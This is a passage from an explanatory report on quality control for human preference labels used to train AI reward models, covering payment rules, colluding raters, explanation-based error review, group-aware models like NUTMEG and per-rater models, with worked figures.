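Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed to motivate raters. Checking 16% of all labels would be expensive, but a company could check a smaller share by paying more for each checked label that is correct. Wright and Leyton-Brown helped introduce a flat-fee system for students grading one another's work, and it reportedly worked well over three years of a large class.

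Spot checks still depend on a trusted judgment. A teaching assistant can provide one for an essay, but when raters disagree about a comparison, an expert sometimes can't.

### What experiments have found

The experimental evidence on these payment rules is mixed. Gao and colleagues count three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. One of the three is Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment on Mechanical Turk, where the two most effective treatments were a version of the truth serum and the penalty for disagreement mentioned earlier. Since a plain penalty also worked, the truth serum may have worked more by making workers attend closely to the task than through its mathematics.

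The study with collusion was the Halloween game described earlier, whose players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Workers in the other experiment had less opportunity. Neither experiment used preference comparisons, so both are weak evidence about how raters with minority tastes would respond.

### Raters who care more about the model than the pay

These rules set pay for each label instead of applying an overall pass mark, so a rater cannot make up for reversed labels on one topic by working honestly on the others, at least if the company's assumptions hold for that topic.

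However, the penalty for a false label may be too small to deter misreporting. Miller and colleagues point out that a company can multiply the scores to outweigh a rater's outside interest, but only up to an amount the company chooses. In their example, a false label loses the rater between 0.06 and 0.07 points. To deter a rater for whom each false label is worth $1, the company would have to pay about $15 a point. The pay for a single "like" would then differ by about $14 depending on whether the colleague agreed, which is nearly the median hourly wage in the union survey. To deter someone offered $10 for each false label, the company would have to pay ten times as much per point.

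Colluding raters are an even bigger problem for the truth serum. Suppose 30% of raters sincerely prefer B and predictions average 20%, as before, but a tenth of the raters secretly agree to always report B. The share reporting B rises to 37%, and the score for B rises from +0.41 to log(0.37/0.20) = +0.62. Because collusion makes B surprisingly common, the rule pays the colluders more and takes the money from honest supporters of A.

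### Explaining a label and judging it again

A company can also look for errors by asking raters to reconsider their own work. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a task in which people read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is true, false or impossible to determine. The study used 500 items chosen because earlier raters had disagreed on them.

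Four trained raters gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

In one item, the text gave a price for newspaper inserts "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and raters had to judge the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two raters answered that this was impossible to determine because the text mentioned only the lowest price, and both later stood by their answer. A third rater called the statement true, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". In the second round, all the raters rejected this explanation, including the rater who wrote it.

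The results show how much disagreement remains after people withdraw their mistakes:

| Stage | Label–explanation pairs | Different labels per item | Agreement (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own authors | 1,712 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the other raters | 1,601 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

The raters withdrew about 11% of their explanations, but many items still had more than one acceptable label. The last row is less informative about error, because removing labels that colleagues reject selects for agreement.

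The middle row may also include some conformity, since raters reread their own explanations alongside everyone else's and could have given way to a more popular view. In the newspaper item, a fourth rater called the statement false because the text said 5 or 6 cents, but later withdrew this explanation, although two of the other three raters accepted it. The method counts this as an error, but the rater may have abandoned a defensible reading.

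Weber-Genzel and colleagues then compared automatic ways of finding the withdrawn labels. About 15% of the 878 different labels in the data were errors, so checking 100 at random would find about 15.

| Method of ranking suspicious labels | Errors among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| How few of 100 crowd workers had chosen the label | 35 |
| How few of the four trained raters had chosen it | 42 |
| GPT-4's judgment of the explanations | 46 |
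| How few approvals colleagues gave the explanations | 47 |

An unusual label was more likely than average to be an error, but 65 of the 100 labels that crowd workers chose least often were not errors by this test, so deleting all 100 would remove more good labels than bad ones. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, did almost as well as human colleagues, so a model could probably do much of the second round today.

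Doing it by hand is expensive. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so the four raters together spent almost 20 minutes of paid work on each item. At that rate, Nvidia's 40,476 comparisons would take more than 13,000 hours, and probably longer because chatbot responses are usually longer than these texts.

The experiment covers one task with four trained raters, including one of the researchers. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to estimate item difficulty separately from lasting differences between the raters, which is possible because every rater rated the same items more than once. However, four raters provide little evidence of how these differences vary across a large workforce.

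This test finds mistakes that raters are willing to admit, so it would miss deliberate misreporting. A rater who wanted a false label to be kept would write a plausible explanation for it and approve it again a month later.

### A separate answer for each group

A company doesn't need second rounds if it can predict which disagreements are systematic. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts MACE, the reliability model that assumes a careful rater always gives the one true answer. NUTMEG assumes one true answer for each group of raters and otherwise works in much the same way. If most women label a comment offensive and most men do not, the model can treat both answers as correct and still identify careless raters.

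Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with known true answers. The simulation had 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. The researchers varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters ignored the items. NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with their real reliability, compared with 0.58 for MACE. It also recovered the minority's answers much better when the groups often disagreed, with little loss of accuracy for the majority.

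Small groups need many more labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of raters, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on its answers. When it made up 10%, even 15 were too few. If five raters are chosen at random for each item, about 59% of items (0.9⁵) get no label from a 10% minority. A company would do better to assign group members to each item than to collect more labels at random.

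The simulation followed NUTMEG's own assumptions, so a good result was to be expected. Ivey and colleagues also used the model to clean real labels, trained classifiers on them, and tested how well the classifiers predicted the labels of people in each group. The cleaning helped with judgments of politeness. For offensiveness, the results did not differ significantly from those of other methods, and the researchers suggest that disagreements about offensiveness did not follow the groups they had used.

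This is a serious limitation for AI feedback. In DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset described earlier, raters agreed with members of their own demographic group about as little as with everyone else. NUTMEG would score a careful rater who differs from their group as unreliable, just as MACE does with a careful rater who differs from the majority. NUTMEG also requires data on each rater's group, and many workers say they would answer demographic questions untruthfully.

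Ivey and colleagues mention that companies could instead form groups from raters' behaviour, though they didn't test this. This method would avoid personal questions but give colluding raters an advantage. If ten colluding raters always favour the same political party, the company could mistake them for a group with its own sincere view and protect their labels. Known groups are also vulnerable, because eight colluding raters in a minority of 15 can decide the group's answer, although they are only about 5% of a workforce of 150.

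### Combining several checks

To identify and remove spammers, Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining the labels with other evidence, such as the time a rater spends on each item, how often clients accepted the rater's earlier work, and the rater's responses to test questions with clear answers. They did not test such a combination, but a simple calculation shows why it could help.

Two checks described earlier don't depend on the rater's opinions. One is a test of 20 clear-cut gold items with a pass mark of 18. In the other, the company repeats 20 items and flags anyone with three or more mismatches. If careful raters are right on 95% of the gold items and consistent on 95% of the repeats, each check flags about 7.5% of them, compared with about 54% of raters who skip a fifth of the work.

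Suppose one rater in ten skips a fifth of the work. A rater who fails one check has about a 45% chance of being a skipper, so removing raters after one failure would be wrong more often than right. After two failed checks, the chance is 85%. Only about 0.6% of careful raters would fail both, if the failures are independent. Requiring two failures would miss 70% of the careless raters in each round, but the company could repeat the checks before removing anybody.

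The failures may not be independent, since a tired rater or one who struggles with the language could fail both. But a careful rater who is always in the minority would fail no more often than one with typical views. The company can still use low agreement to decide whom to check first.

As before, a rater who skews only a topic absent from the gold items would pass both checks.

### Keeping every rater's labels

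A company that removes fewer raters will have more disagreement in its data. Majority voting would hide that disagreement, but the company can instead train a model to predict each rater's judgments.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) presented an early model of this kind. Most of the network was shared and learned from every rater's labels, but each rater also had a separate output that learned only from their own. The model could then predict each rater's label for a new text, even if that rater had never seen it. If a single answer was needed, the researchers could take a majority vote of these predictions.

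They tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 100, the model scored 59.5 at predicting the majority label, compared with 57.3 for a model trained only on majority labels. Keeping the raters separate added less than two minutes to about 20 minutes of training.

Predicted disagreement also helped identify where the model was likely to be wrong. The researchers measured it as the share of predicted "yes" labels times the share of "no" labels, which can be at most 0.25. It averaged 0.05 when the model's majority prediction was correct and 0.17 when it was wrong. A company could have a person review texts with high predicted disagreement.

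Results were weaker on a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled emotions in Reddit posts. The model beat majority-label training on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it did better on four of the six, though the ranges of the scores largely overlapped. Some of the other raters had never used certain labels, so the model's outputs for those raters had no examples of those labels to learn from. Preference data would also have too few examples per rater. Nvidia's later project averaged about 20 to 30 labels per rater, far too few to train a separate output for each person.

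Newer results suggest that keeping every label can also preserve too much noise. On real data, Ivey and colleagues tested a model with one output per rater, trained on uncleaned labels. On politeness, it predicted the groups' opinions less well than a model trained on NUTMEG's labels, and even majority voting often helped. On offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues argue that models of individual raters capture diverse opinions but don't account for mistakes or adversarial labels.

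A simpler option for preference comparisons is to train the reward model on the share of raters who chose each response. If 70% prefer A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points. If the company keeps only the majority label for such pairs, every label favours A, and training pushes the lead much higher.

### The cost of preserving minority labels

Suppose 30% of people sincerely prefer response B on some topic, and 10 of a company's 100 raters secretly decide to choose B every time. If the other 90 are typical, 27 of them choose B honestly, and the total for B is 37.

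| How the company combines the labels | Labels for B if everyone is honest | Labels for B with ten dishonest raters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all 100 raters | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three random raters per item | 22% | 31% |
| Every label kept | 30% | 37% |

A majority vote of all 100 removes both the skew and the honest minority. Keeping every label represents the minority but adds seven percentage points of false support, which reduces A's lead in the reward model from 0.85 to 0.53. Nothing in the labels distinguishes the ten dishonest choices from the 27 honest ones.

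Majority voting offers little protection in practice because companies rarely collect 100 labels for one comparison. With three raters per item, the skew shifts the result by nine points, more than when the company keeps every label.

Colluding raters can gain more influence if a company gives small groups extra weight. Suppose it counts a majority group of 135 raters and a minority group of 15 equally, using one answer for each. The eight colluding raters in the earlier example could then control half the total weight. The same weighting would give eight honest members of the minority group that influence too, which is presumably why the company adopted it.

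Keeping each rater's labels separate makes skew easier to undo. If a journalist or a colleague later exposes the ten raters, the company can delete their labels and retrain the reward model, provided it recorded who gave each label. If it kept only the majority's answers, it would have to collect the labels again.
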